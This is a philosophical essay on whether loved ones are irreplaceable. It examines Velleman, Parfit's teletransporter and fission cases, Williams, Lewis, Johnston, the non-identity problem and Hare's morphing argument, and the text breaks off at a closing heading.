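David Velleman thinks people are irreplaceable because of the value they have as persons. He follows Kant in thinking that this value, which people have as rational beings, makes them ends in themselves, so it is a mistake to rank them as means to something else. On his view, we love someone when we see this value in them and our emotional defences fall. Anna's walk and her jokes matter because they let Ben see the person in front of him.

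Velleman's view has the advantage of explaining a kind of guilt. If Ben agreed to the swap in a confused moment and then came to his senses, he would probably feel that he had wronged Anna by treating her as replaceable, even though she was no worse off. But the duplicate is a person too, and so is everybody else. Bagley remarks that Velleman makes people special only in the way that preschool children learn they are special, which is little comfort to someone who wants to be special to Ben. Saunders and Stern think Velleman has described respect, not love. His account implies that the duplicate's arrival does not make up for losing Anna, but it can't easily explain why Ben should miss her more than a stranger would.

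Saunders and Stern mention that Nora Kreft tries to solve the problem with an account based on desire. Desire could supply what Velleman leaves out. If Ben wants to keep talking to Anna and finding out how she sees the world, then when she leaves he loses something that a stranger never wanted. It is less clear how desire could explain why he wants to talk to Anna in particular, because the duplicate sees the world exactly as she does.

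Saunders and Stern's own solution comes from Hegel. They distinguish properties that everyone has in the same way, such as weighing 63 kilograms, from properties that different people have in different ways, such as being funny. A comedian may be funnier than Corrina, the woman in their example, but he isn't funny in her way, with her warmth and timing. So anyone who loves Corrina's humour already loves Corrina. This is a good reply to the problem about Beatrice and Carmen, because Carmen's charm is her own and can't be Beatrice's charm with a little more added.

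It is a much weaker reply to the swap. Corrina's duplicate would tell the same jokes with the same warmth and timing. Saunders and Stern could insist that the humour still wouldn't be Corrina's, but then they would be assuming the difference between the two women that they set out to explain. They do say that Hegel's position commits him to some version of Leibniz's principle that no two things are exactly alike. Anna and her duplicate don't violate that principle, but only because they have different pasts, so the difference between them is again one of history.

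Kenneth Henley argued in 1977 that there could be no reason of the kind these philosophers are looking for. A reason can always apply, at least in principle, to more than one case, so no reason could apply only to Anna. Henley concluded that valuing someone as an individual is non-rational. He didn't think it was irrational, because it is one of the natural human tendencies that underlie our practice of giving reasons, and it would be inappropriate to judge it by the standards of that practice. He thought the same was true of concern for oneself. If someone asks why it matters to you that *you* go on living, and not just someone like you, the best answer you can give may be "because I am I", which isn't a reason.

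Frankfurt likewise held that love neither has nor needs reasons. Bagley answers him with the philosopher Troy Jollimore's example of a man who feels a deep and selfless concern for a 1959 Mickey Mantle baseball card. If the man sees nothing about the card that makes it worth caring about, he seems to be suffering from a compulsion. This objection has less force, if any, against Grau. In *Love and History* he allows that certain facts help to make sense of our attachment to individuals: people have experiences, most of them are responsible for what they do, and they often love us back. No single fact of this kind covers every case, since a mother loves her newborn baby long before the baby is responsible for what it does. But such facts make attachment to Anna intelligible in a way that attachment to a baseball card is not.

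None of this proves that Ben ought to prefer Anna to the duplicate. Grau, drawing on the philosopher Mark Johnston, responds to the demand for proof by saying that justification has to stop somewhere, and that attachments to particular people are among the things we use to justify everything else. This is a respectable defence, but it shows only that Ben is entitled to his attachment. It doesn't give someone who lacks that attachment a reason to acquire it.

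Díez and Iacona think that love has reasons, which lie in the properties of the beloved. They argue that in one sense those reasons carry over to a perfect replica. They distinguish the reasons a person's evidence gives him from the reasons the facts give him. If a swimmer mistakes a harmless robot for a shark, his evidence gives him reason to be afraid, but the facts do not. Similarly, if a duplicate of Anna has every property for which Ben loves Anna, the facts give him reason to love the duplicate, whether or not he knows about her. They admit that they have no argument against someone who thinks irreplaceability is essential to love.

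Their conclusion also depends on which properties Ben loves Anna for. If his years with her are among them, the duplicate lacks something he loves Anna for. Even if Ben has reason to love the duplicate, it doesn't follow that he should accept her instead of Anna, just as a father's reasons to love his second daughter don't make her a replacement for his first.

### Goodwill towards strangers

Nearly all of these examples involve someone who already loves a particular individual. Most goodwill isn't like that, and Frankfurt's remark about charity suggests it may work differently. A donor who wants to help the poor usually doesn't mind which poor people he helps.

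But "any poor person will do" describes how the donor chooses whom to help. It doesn't follow that he would accept a substitute for the people who need help. He wants the people who are hungry to eat, and he can want that without knowing who they are. Suppose he pays for a hungry man's dinner, and the restaurant turns the man away and gives the meal to somebody who has already eaten. The donor would not be satisfied that somebody had enjoyed the meal. He also would not be pleased to learn that poverty in his town had fallen because the poor had died and richer people had moved into their houses.

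Care doesn't have to be strong to be about someone in particular. A bus passenger who gives up her seat to an old man will have forgotten him by the evening, but she still does it for him. If a different old man took the seat first, she would probably feel that it had gone to the wrong person.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya suggests that such concern might rest on a person's humanity alone. In a 2014 article that Bagley discusses, he argues that the bare fact that someone is human makes it reasonable to love her, although it doesn't oblige anybody to. If he is right, Ben could reasonably love a stranger who has no special charm and no history with him. Setiya uses this kind of love to argue that morality doesn't require us to save the greater number when we can't save everyone. Saving one person and letting five die would be hard to justify if people were interchangeable containers of value,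 but it is easier to justify if the rescuer may act for the sake of that one person. Bagley thinks the argument fails, and that love based on someone's humanity is only one of several kinds of love.

Setiya's *Other People* (2023) gives personal acquaintance a role in love and in concern for individuals as such. To explain what acquaintance is and why it matters, he draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who wrote about the moral significance of meeting another person face to face. The passenger on the bus has met the old man face to face, while a donor who gives through a charity may never meet anyone he feeds. If concern for individuals as such requires acquaintance, the donor's goodwill differs in kind from the passenger's, even if the donor gives up far more.

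That wouldn't make the people he feeds replaceable, because a want can be about everyone actually alive now, including people the donor has never met. Velleman's account may also be more useful here than it was for love. If every person is an end in herself, we have reason not to treat strangers as replaceable, even when we feel very little for them.

But goodwill can exist without that kind of respect. A man may like having birds in his garden and put out seed for them every winter. He is glad to see a robin, and he doesn't know or mind if it isn't the same one as last year.

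## The view that a duplicate is as good as the original

The best-known argument for accepting a duplicate is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He starts with people's concern for their own futures and turns to love only later. He claims that if a machine destroyed you and made an exact copy, this would be about as good for you as ordinary survival. If he is right, neither Anna nor Ben has much reason to dread what such a machine would do to her.

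### The teletransporter

In Parfit's story, a traveller goes to Mars by "teletransporter". He presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. The man who wakes up there seems to remember pressing the button, and he has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Parfit calls this duplicate a Replica.

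Some readers of science fiction see this as a fast way to travel. Others think that the traveller dies when he presses the button, and that the man on Mars is someone else who is exactly like him.

A second story seems to support the pessimists. A new scanner leaves the traveller intact, so after pressing the button he walks out of the cubicle still on Earth. He learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. His Replica, who is healthy, speaks to him from Mars by video link and promises to care for his wife and children and finish the book he is writing. Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, calls this the Branch-Line Case, because the dying man is on a short branch while the main line continues on Mars. Here it seems obvious that the Replica is someone else, since he feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself.

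Parfit denies that the man on Earth is almost as badly off as anyone else with a few days to live. The inference is natural, though, and he needs another case to show why he rejects it.

Quine distrusted this method because he doubted that our words have any settled meaning in circumstances so unlike those we have needed them for. Parfit replies that most of us react strongly to such stories, and that our reactions reveal what we believe about ourselves. That is a good defence of using the stories to find out what people believe, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are true, and Parfit thinks some of them are false.

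### Fission

Parfit tells the next story about himself, but it works equally well for Anna. Suppose she is one of three identical triplets, and consider four operations:

1. Surgeons move Anna's whole brain into the body of a sister whose own brain is beyond saving. Anna survives and has a new body.
2. Surgeons remove a diseased half of Anna's brain. She survives, just as many real people have survived a stroke that put one half out of action.
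3. Surgeons move one half of Anna's brain into a sister's body and destroy the other half. If she would survive the first two operations, it seems clear that she would survive this one.
4. Surgeons move each half into a different sister's body. Two women wake up, and each has Anna's character and seems to remember her life.

The fourth operation is a case of fission, in which two later people continue one person equally well. Parfit assumes that either half of the brain could do everything the whole does. He admits that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain, but he regards this as a technical obstacle. One stream of consciousness has already been split into two, which might have seemed impossible in principle. After surgeons cut the fibres between the halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, tests showed that patients could be aware of one thing on one side and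 something else on the other, without being aware of both together.

We can call the two women Left and Right. It is odd to say that Anna died because both halves of the operation succeeded, when either half alone would have saved her. Nothing could make her Left and not Right, or Right and not Left, because the two halves are exactly alike. If she is both, then Left and Right could move to opposite ends of the Earth, forget each other's faces and later play tennis as strangers, and we would have to say that one person was playing against herself.

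Parfit concludes that Anna is best described as neither Left nor Right, but he thinks this should hardly trouble her. Her relation to Left is exactly what it would have been if the surgeons had destroyed the other half of her brain, and then she would have survived as Left. So her relation to Left contains everything she needs for survival, and so does her relation to Right. Only identity is missing, because one person can't be identical to two. Parfit compares someone who regards this as death to someone who thinks that taking a drug to double his remaining years would kill him.

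If Anna can have everything that matters in survival without being identical to anyone who wakes up, then identity is not what matters.

The argument assumes that the value of Anna's relation to Left can't depend on what happens to Right. The English philosopher Bernard Williams had set a similar requirement for identity, that whether a later person is the same as an earlier one can't depend on what happens to anyone else. Parfit illustrates this requirement with a traveller whose Replica wakes up on Mars. Suppose we say that the traveller is his Replica as long as there is only one. If scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, later make another Replica from the same record, we must say that the traveller has ceased to exist on Mars, although nobody there notices anything. Williams took such cases to show that a Replica is never the original, even if the machine makes only one. Parfit agrees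 that events on Io can't make such an important difference, but concludes that what matters must be something other than identity. We can't tell from the case alone which of them is right.

### What matters instead

Parfit replaces identity with what he calls Relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both. He defines the two terms in his 1976 paper *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as the link between a memory and the experience remembered, or between an intention and the act that carries it out, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links, each strong enough. Anna at eighty may remember almost nothing of being ten, but she is still continuous with that child if she was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on back through her life.

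A Replica has Relation R to the original, but the cause is a scanner and a radio signal instead of a living brain. Parfit argues that the cause doesn't matter. People care more about keeping their brains than their kidneys because the brain carries their memories and character, so another carrier should do just as well. He compares this to artificial eyes that give blind people exactly the same sensations and true beliefs as ordinary eyes would. Nobody could sensibly refuse them because they are not the usual cause of sight. He says the cause doesn't even have to be reliable, since a treatment that rarely works is just as good as a reliable one for the patients it cures.

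This rests on a view of what people are that Parfit calls Reductionism. In *The unimportance of identity*, he says that a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events are enough for a person to exist, and that there is no soul or further fact. When the French Socialist Party split in two in 1881, somebody might have asked whether it had survived as one of the new parties. They could have known everything that happened in the split and still had no answer. Parfit calls such a question empty, and he thinks it is equally empty to ask whether the traveller wakes up on Mars. If we decide to say that he doesn't, we mean only that the brain and body are new and that Relation R has an unusual cause, and we still have to ask how much those facts matter.

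Parfit thinks it matters very little whether your present brain and body make the trip. He allows that it may not be irrational to mildly prefer that they do, just as someone may want to keep her wedding ring rather than an identical one. But he thinks it would be irrational to care a great deal.

The dying man in the Branch-Line Case is harder to console, because the Replica continues the man who pressed the button and not quite the man who now faces death. Parfit compares his situation to taking a kind of sleeping pill, which Parfit himself had taken. Someone who takes it stays awake for an hour but later remembers nothing of the second half. If she solves a problem in that half-hour, she has to leave herself a note. Because she won't remember the half-hour, it is also a short branch of her life, but nobody thinks she dies when she falls asleep.

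The pill case doesn't involve two people awake at once, so Parfit adds a case in which he divides his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam. Each half tries a different calculation, unaware of what the other is thinking, and then the halves reunite. Parfit concludes that if the dying man and his Replica overlap only briefly, the dying man has almost everything that matters. He says that a Replica who had lived separately for forty years would be much less good.

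These comparisons are weakest on the point that matters most to the dying man. The exam ends with both streams of thought in one mind, and the pill-taker's body wakes up the next morning, but the man on Earth will not rejoin anybody. Parfit admits that this is one of the cases in which his view is hardest to believe. He also expected never to lose his fear of the teletransporter entirely, and compared it to the fear he felt when looking down through a window at the top of a skyscraper, knowing that he was in no danger. A defender of his view can say the same about Ben's dismay at the swap, which may be real and widespread without being evidence that anything terrible has happened.

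### Mary Smith's Replica

Parfit discusses love using an imaginary community that the philosopher Thomas Nagel invented. Once a year, everyone over thirty enters a machine that destroys them and makes a Replica whose body has not aged. The members have decided never to make two Replicas of the same person. Parfit imagines moving there and falling in love with Mary Smith. After she first uses the machine, he says, he would love her Replica and ought to. He means that the best kind of love would pass to the Replica, who has Mary's psychology and a body exactly like hers, not that he would have a moral duty to love her.

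He then considers why a lover might refuse. The lover might believe that Mary's identity is a deep further fact, which the machine can't preserve, but Parfit thinks there is no such fact. The lover might grieve as if Mary had died, but this is a mistake if replication is about as good as survival. Mary presumably agrees, since she chose to enter the machine. Or the lover might love her particular body. Parfit doubts that anyone loves like that, because even a purely physical obsession is with a *kind* of body, and could pass to an identical twin. If none of these explains the lover's refusal, his love has stopped for no reason, which makes it an inferior kind of love.

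Love itself could not pass to an identical twin in that way. A twin has her own mind and did not spend those months or years with the lover, and Parfit says that mutual love involves a shared history. The Replica has quasi-memories of that history, which is Parfit's term for apparent memories that come from experiences someone really had, whether or not the person remembering them is the one who had them. So the twin is disqualified because she doesn't continue Mary's mental life. If a machine could replace the twin's psychology with Mary's, Parfit's objection to her would no longer apply.

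Mary's consent makes the example easier to accept. Suppose somebody instead forced her into the machine while she begged for her life. A lover who then greeted the Replica without distress would seem callous, even if Mary had been wrong about what the machine would do to her. Parfit could agree that forcing her was a serious wrong and still deny that she had suffered anything like death. His view about what matters in survival therefore doesn't justify replacing people who object.

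### Loving a person or a type

The name Mary Smith comes from Williams, who was worried about this kind of love. In *Problems of the Self*, Williams imagines copying all the information in a person's brain into a storage device and then printing it into several new bodies. The resulting women are separate people in the token sense but the same person, Mary Smith, in the type sense. Similarly, a room with two Smiths and three Robinsons would contain five people in the token sense and two in the type sense. Grau uses the same distinction in his reply to Pascal.

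Williams thinks that a man who loved one of these women just because she was a Mary Smith would really love the type. He would visit the rather run-down Mary Smith who lived nearby for want of a better one, as an opera lover goes to a poor provincial performance of *Figaro* because it is better than no *Figaro* at all. Williams also describes a happier possibility, in which the women become less alike as they have different experiences, and a man might come to love one of them *despite* her being a Mary Smith. But he thinks much of what we call loving a person would begin to break down. He says it is misleading to claim that loving a person is basically loving a body, but that the alternatives are no more attractive.

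Parfit agrees that it would be disturbing to love a type, which can't love anyone back any more than the number nine can. He accepts that fifty Replicas of Greta Garbo as she was at thirty could sensibly be called tokens of one type. But he denies that a man who loves Mary's Replica in Nagel's community loves a type. Each year one woman continues the life of the woman before her, and the man follows that life from body to body. Nagel thought that people are essentially their brains, which would mean that Mary the person dies in the machine. Parfit says that even then the man can love a "series-person", an individual who has a succession of brains, much as a phoenix would live through a series of birds.

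Williams's passage is about several copies that exist at the same time. Parfit only suggests that Williams may have thought a single Replica would raise the same problem. Parfit's answer to that thought succeeds, because following one continuing life is quite unlike collecting performances of *Figaro*.

Parfit's argument works less well if the machine makes a second Replica of Mary. By his own principle, the second Replica shouldn't make much difference to the lover's relation to the first. So if the lover loved an individual before, he can't now love only a type. Parfit's best answer is that the lover would have reason to love both women, each as a continuation of Mary, and that his love would then follow their separate histories as they grew apart. On this answer he doesn't love a type, but his reason for loving Mary becomes a reason to love two people.

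### Real and copied history

Fission may not support Parfit's conclusion about Mary Smith. Grau points out that both people who come out of a fission share the original's real history, while a duplicate has only a simulated one. If Anna divides, Left and Right each have half of the brain Anna had when she met Ben. Ben could accept that neither woman is strictly identical to Anna but that his friendship with Anna continues with both, and still reject a Replica made last week from new matter. Fission would give him a reason to think that he doesn't care about strict identity, but no reason to accept a copy.

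Parfit can reply with the second half of his argument, which follows the fission case. There he claims that the cause of Relation R is unimportant, and he supports this with the comparison with artificial eyes. A defender can also draw on Williams, who considers a man whose doctors move all the information in his brain into a device, repair the brain and then put the information back. Williams thinks we would not dream of denying that this man really remembers his past. If passing through a machine doesn't make his memories fake, the Replica's link to Anna's past is not obviously fake either, since Anna's meeting with Ben caused the Replica's memory of it.

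Ben can still say that he wants the woman who was there, not just a woman whose memories come from someone who was. The example of artificial eyes doesn't answer him. We value eyes mainly for what they let us see, so other eyes with the same effects are as good, but whether we value friends mainly for their effects is the question in dispute. Parfit's example of the wedding ring supports Ben's view more than Parfit intended, because it shows that a thing's actual past can make it reasonable to want that very thing. Parfit would answer that in Ben's case only the old brain and body are missing, while everything Ben liked talking to is still present. But this won't persuade Ben unless he already thinks that what he liked talking to was a psychology that could pass from one body to another.

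So Parfit's argument is stronger against the claim that identity matters than it is in favour of duplicates.

### Two people before the split

David Lewis thought that we don't have to choose between identity and Relation R, because both matter. According to Parfit, Lewis held that when someone is going to divide, there are two people all along, who share a body and all their thoughts until the split. They are like two bus routes that share a road out of town before they separate. Left and Right both existed before the operation, and both are still alive afterwards, so nobody has lost her identity.

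Parfit replies that Relation R can still hold without identity. Suppose that Right dies the day after the operation and Left lives for another forty years. Before the operation, the two women share a single mental life, which has Relation R to everything Left will later do. Right can therefore look forward to forty years of what matters in survival if Relation R is what matters, but only one day if identity is, and Lewis can't accept both answers.

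A defender of Lewis could say that before the split Right can't have any thought that Left doesn't also have. So neither can hope that she herself will live, and they can only share the hope that at least one of them will. But this concedes Parfit's point, because Left's survival would then fulfil Right's hope. *Self-Conception and Personal Identity* (2005) also concludes that Parfit wins the exchange.

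Parfit also objects that Lewis counts two people now only because of what will happen later. Parfit compares this to saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

That consequence is especially strange in Ben's case. If continuity through a scanner is enough to make someone's life a single life, then on Lewis's way of counting, both the woman who flies away and the woman who stays behind met Ben years ago. The duplicate would therefore qualify even if Ben insisted on someone who was there. But whether he made one friend or two that day would depend on whether somebody switched on a machine years later.

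### Concern without a deeper justification

Parfit assumes that if identity is nothing beyond certain facts about bodies and minds, then it can matter only as much as those facts do. Mark Johnston's *Reasons and reductionism* (1992) denies that the importance of the ordinary boundaries between people depends on any further fact. He argues that if our practical concerns survive criticism, then those boundaries are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets". Being married, for comparison, consists in two people having said some words and signed some papers under the right conditions. Few people care much about sounds and ink as such, but it doesn't follow that they shouldn't care whether they are married.

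Johnston also questions the demand for a justification. Grau quotes him as saying that people ask for one because they assume that a concern is justified only if having it makes the world go better. But nothing further, Johnston argues, justifies the concern that the world should go better. He concludes that concern for oneself and for particular loved ones deserves the benefit of the doubt until somebody shows that it is unreasonable, because it is natural and fundamental.

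According to Garrett's *Johnston on Fission* (2004), Johnston treats fission, in which one person divides into two, as a paradox. He thinks that it is indeterminate who is who afterwards, and that such cases have no implications for what we should value in the actual world. Garrett disputes both claims, but Johnston's approach has some appeal even if one doesn't accept all of it. Someone could decide that dividing would be nearly as good as surviving, because our usual ideas about identity break down there, and still care about their identity in every case where those ideas work.

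Parfit replies that ordinary concern depends on a belief that most of us hold, often without being aware of it, that our survival involves a deep further fact. When he fears the teletransporter, he fears that this fact will be missing on Mars. But if there is no such fact, it is missing from ordinary survival too, and the fear has no basis. If Ben's attachment to Anna depends on the same false belief, it does not survive the kind of criticism that Johnston says it must.

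Whether Ben's attachment depends on that belief is partly a question about Ben. If he learned that Anna had no soul, he might well still want Anna and not the duplicate. Parfit would then have refuted a theory that Ben might have held about his attachment, without undermining the attachment itself.

Parfit can also deny that his conclusion depends on strange cases. In his 1976 paper, he points out that identity and Relation R already differ in everyday life, because identity is all-or-nothing and connectedness fades. You are less strongly connected to yourself in old age than to yourself next year, so if Relation R is what matters, it may not be irrational to care less about your old age. This gives his view consequences in the actual world, but it less clearly supports the claim that a duplicate is as good as the original, since Ben could agree that connectedness matters and still want it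 to have its usual cause.

Guillot and O'Brien (2023) argue in *Self Matters* that a person's special relation to herself as an agent gives her a reason for self-concern. If they are right, Anna may have a reason to resist replacement that Ben doesn't share, because he doesn't have that relation to her.

### What someone who accepted Parfit's view would want

Suppose that Parfit has persuaded Ben. Ben still wants something about Anna, and we can write his want in the notation used earlier. Let Cxa mean that x continues the psychology of Anna as she is now:

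- W[∃x(Cxa ∧ Fx)]. Ben wants there to be someone who continues Anna and who flourishes.

Ben's want is de dicto in form, since anyone who continues Anna would satisfy it. But the description of what he wants includes Anna's name, just as the collector's "any guitar that Hendrix played" includes Hendrix's. A duplicate of Anna would satisfy Ben, but a duplicate of Clara or a happy stranger would not. This want is therefore very different from wanting at least one human to flourish. Someone who had it for Anna, Ben and Clara would need a separate continuation of each, and one excellent person could not replace all three.

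It probably also rules out a perfect likeness that came about by chance. If a woman on a distant planet happened to have Anna's character and apparent memories, nothing in Anna's life would have caused them. Parfit allows any cause, but without a causal link it is doubtful that the two women would be connected at all.

If Ben is persuaded by Parfit's argument, he should not be indifferent to the swap either. Mary Smith's machine leaves one woman to love, but after the swap there are two, because Anna is alive on the other planet. When Parfit imagines his own division, he assumes that the woman who loves him will love both of the resulting people, though she could not give each of them her undivided attention. Ben would likewise have reason to love both Anna and the duplicate. He could enjoy the duplicate's company without any sense of betrayal, but he should still care how Anna is doing,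 and might wish he could hear from her. Parfit's argument does not support the idea that Ben can stop caring about Anna because he has her duplicate.

How good a copy is depends partly on the age of the scan. If the machine used a ten-year-old scan, and Ben met Anna eight years ago, the resulting woman would never have heard of him, because she would continue Anna as she was two years before they met. Connectedness can also be lost over many generations of copying. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing. One of them, Eve, has an unbroken chain of successors, but the fiftieth remembers nothing of her life and shares none of her distinctive traits. Parfit thinks continuity and connectedness both matter, so this successor would be a poor continuation of Eve despite the unbroken chain.

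A copy does not have to be exact, either. Parfit says that he would welcome losing some of his features, including his untidiness and his fear of flying, and that a future person's value to him depends partly on whether he himself regards that person's features as good. By the same reasoning, an altered copy of Anna would be an improvement for Anna only if she valued the changes. If Ben had the machine remove her habit of disagreeing with him, he would be judging the copy by his own standard instead of hers.

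People who accept the whole argument can still respond to it differently. Parfit observes that, for someone who believed in the further fact, his conclusion makes ordinary survival about as bad as teletransportation used to seem, rather than making teletransportation as good as ordinary survival used to seem. A carer might therefore come to think that replacing people is fine because keeping them alive never mattered as much as he had supposed. Parfit, by contrast, found that his own death seemed less bad to him and that he had become more concerned about the lives of other people.

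## The view that what matters is that there be people of the right kind

Someone persuaded by Parfit still wants a person who continues Anna. A more permissive view drops that condition, so a stranger whose life went as well as Anna's could take her place. This view is most appealing when there is nobody yet to replace, as when people plan to have a child.

### Mary's choice

Harrington (2022), in *Assessing the person-affecting approach to the non-identity problem*, describes a woman called Mary who sees her doctor before trying to conceive. If she conceives now, the child will have significant health problems. If she first takes pills for two months, the child will be healthy. Mary finds the pills inconvenient and conceives at once. Her daughter, Mariette, has serious health problems but a life well worth living.

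Most people think that Mary did something wrong. The obvious explanation, that she made things worse for Mariette, seems to fail. A woman usually releases one egg per cycle and sperm live for only a few days, so a child conceived two months later would have come from a different egg and sperm. If Mary had waited, that child, whom we can call Marcel, would have existed instead of Mariette, so Mariette has missed no better life.

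This is the non-identity problem. It arises because many people also accept Parfit's formula that "what is bad must be bad for someone", and Mary's choice seems bad for nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies the same reasoning to climate policy. Any serious policy would change when many people conceive, and so who is born. The people who eventually suffer from a reckless policy would probably never have existed under a careful one. Parfit asked how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

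### Worse for "her child"

Many philosophers respond by giving up Parfit's formula and saying that Mary made the world worse without making it worse for anyone. Hare's 2007 paper offers a different explanation, that Mary makes things "de dicto worse for the health of her future child" (quoted in Harney 2023, *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*). The words "her future child" pick out Mariette if Mary conceives now and Marcel if she waits, and Mariette is less healthy than Marcel would have been. So Mary has made things worse for her child, whoever that turns out to be, without making them worse for any particular child.

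Mary's concern for her future child is de dicto care for whoever fills that role. It can be just as decent as the safety officer Tess's concern for accident victims. Before conceiving, Mary can give up smoking and save money for whichever child she has. If a woman refused to do this until she knew which child she would have, she would not be showing a deeper kind of love.

Concern for whoever fills a role looks worse once somebody fills it. If Mary wanted only that the child she raises be healthy, whoever that is, she would have a reason to swap Mariette for a healthier baby on the maternity ward. We expect a parent's concern to become concern for a particular child by the time the child is born. Hare's explanation relies only on the concern parents have before that change, so it doesn't support replacing people who already exist.

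Critics doubt that this view explains even Mary's case. Parfit considered a similar proposal and set it aside, because no familiar moral principle lets us infer "she acted wrongly" from "she made things worse for her child" when "her child" does not refer to a particular child. Weinberg (2012) argues in *Existence* that only people who do, did or will exist matter morally, which leaves out Marcel. But this principle is hard for Mary to use, because she is deciding whether Marcel will exist.

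David Boonin objects to Hare's comparison of Mary with Tess. According to Räsänen, Boonin says Tess's job could be either to reduce the damage that accidents do to their victims or to ensure that accident victims end up as healthy as possible. Only the first is a sensible job, because Tess could do the second by steering accidents towards athletes. But Mary's choice resembles the second, because waiting would have given her a different, healthier child without sparing anybody an illness. Boonin adds that if a new doctor with too many applicants cared in this way about the health of "my patients", he ought to turn the sick ones away.

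Räsänen replies with a case about a water inspector called Lisa, who must send contaminated water to one of two districts. In wealthy Suburbicon, the people who fall ill would drop from 100 to 90 on a scale of health. In poor Shacktown, they would drop from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks Lisa should choose Suburbicon, even though the illness would do more damage there, because whoever fell ill would end up at 90 rather than 75. He says the doctor's case is different because the doctor is giving people a benefit, while Lisa is protecting them from harm.

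This reply is not very convincing. A doctor who treats a disease also protects people from harm. And Lisa's choice can be explained more simply, since the people of Shacktown already exist and are already worse off, so she can spare them for their own sakes. A better defence of Hare might be that a doctor's purpose is to help the sick, which a doctor who selects healthy patients defeats. But Mary would have left nobody untreated by waiting. If that is right, whether role-based concern is decent depends on what the role is for.

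Harney objects that comparing whoever occupies each position hides the difference between making someone worse off and having different people. He considers two pairs of outcomes. Every outcome contains two people, one thriving and one moderately well off. In the first pair, the same woman exists in both outcomes, thriving in one and moderately well off in the other, while her companion is a different person in each. In the second pair, the outcomes have nobody in common. Someone who looks only at positions must say that the outcomes within each pair are equally good. Yet in the first pair, one outcome is worse for the woman and better for nobody.

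That is a strong objection to caring only about positions. Hare can avoid it, because he says that it also matters morally whether something is bad for a particular person. He has more trouble with another of Harney's cases, in which Ivy would have a miserable life if she existed, and nobody would exist in her place if she didn't. Surely it is better not to create her, but comparing Ivy with whoever would otherwise have her position can't explain why, since nobody would have it.

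### Morphing one person into another

Hare also has an argument that starts from goodwill towards particular people and ends with a preference for different ones. It appears in Hare (2009), in *The ethics of morphing*, and he develops it in his 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness*. It has three premises:

1. If one outcome is better for somebody than another, and worse for nobody, a minimally decent person prefers it.
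2. Anyone could have been very slightly different in any respect.
3. Rational preferences are transitive. If you prefer C to B and B to A, you prefer C to A.

Suppose Jack is a newborn baby. Imagine a world that is just like the actual one except that Jack has slightly darker hair and is slightly better off. By the second premise this baby is still Jack, so by the first premise we should prefer that world for his sake. Now imagine a third world that differs just as slightly from the second, and in which the baby is again slightly better off. After enough steps we reach Jill, who is nothing like Jack and much better off. By the third premise, we should prefer the world with Jill to the world with Jack.

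No step seems to replace anybody. The argument works because preference is transitive, while "could have been" is not. In Lewis's terms, each baby is a counterpart of the one before, but Jill is not a counterpart of Jack.

The same reasoning applies to whole populations. Suppose we can pair off the people in two worlds so that everyone in the second world is at least as well off as their partner in the first, and at least one person is better off. Then, Hare argues, we should prefer the second world. He calls this attitude anonymous benevolence. In a review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell points out that this is radical, because we would have to prefer that happier people had existed in place of our friends and families.

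Even so, the argument doesn't directly support killing Anna and creating a happier newcomer. A world where this happened would still include Anna's shortened life, so it would contain one more person than the world in which she lives on, and the people in the two worlds couldn't be paired one to one. The argument implies only that we should prefer a world in which a happier stranger had been born instead of Anna.

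Ben may resist even that. Chappell, in *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* (2011), imagines that Jack is your beloved disabled son. You want him to be better off, so you prefer each successive world in the series as long as the baby in it is still Jack. But you needn't prefer the next world, where a slightly happier baby is no longer Jack. A parent of the baby in the previous world would want that improvement for that baby's sake, but you are Jack's parent. A commenter adds that it doesn't matter if we can't say exactly where in the series the baby stops being Jack, as long as you prefer some world in which the baby clearly is Jack to some later world in which the baby clearly isn't.

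Hare replied in the comments by distinguishing two attitudes. You *wishfully* favour a world if, given what you know, you wish it were the actual one. You *actively* favour one world over another if, not knowing which of the two is actual, you would choose it and would be glad to learn that it was actual. Hare claims transitivity only for active favouring. So a parent who must choose between having Jack and having Jill should choose Jill, but a parent who already has Jack can celebrate his birthday and be glad that she ignored her doctor's advice.

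This makes the conclusion much less alarming for Ben, who knows that Anna exists. Chappell still doubts that active favouring has to be transitive. His post *Option-Dependent Preferences* (2011) imagines a short series with two babies between Jack and Jill, and a button for each of the four worlds. If all four buttons work, each baby might come to exist, so you should prefer each improvement for the sake of the baby it would benefit, and you end up pressing Jill's button. But if only Jack's and Jill's buttons work, you can't bring about a world that is better for Jack, and choosing Jack is no worse for Jill than any other option she could exist in, so you may press either.

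The drawback of this reply is that buttons you would never press affect which button you ought to press. Hare thinks this is irrational. Chappell answers that the two middle buttons are relevant even if you don't press them, because they add people who might exist and for whose sake you should choose. This position is coherent, but it requires rejecting a principle about choice that most people find obvious.

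Harman (2015), in *Review of The Limits of Kindness*, worries that the argument proves too much. Suppose a woman could conceive a healthy child now, or wait and have a different child with some special advantage. Waiting isn't morally required, but on Hare's argument it would be indecent not to wait. Hare might borrow a reply from Räsänen, who says that there is always some moral reason to choose the better-off child, but that a small difference does not create an obligation.

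Harman also questions the link between preferring an outcome and bringing it about. She asks whether we would prefer to cut off Joe's arm as the only way to save his life, or to lie to him and cheat him out of a job he wants. Joe is better off in the second case, but we act wrongly in it. So a decent person might think one situation is better than another and still refuse to bring about the better one. By the same reasoning, someone could accept that a world with a happier stranger would be better than one with Anna, without concluding that anyone may get rid of Anna.

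Hare thinks his argument has a limit. When we know a great deal about two people, their lives may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. We may then be unable to build a series of steady improvements that leads from one to the other. Ben's knowledge of Anna may therefore keep the argument from ranking a slightly happier stranger above her. But Harman notes that this depends on Ben's knowledge, not his love, so the same would be true for a detective who knew enough about Anna.

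### Replaceable lives

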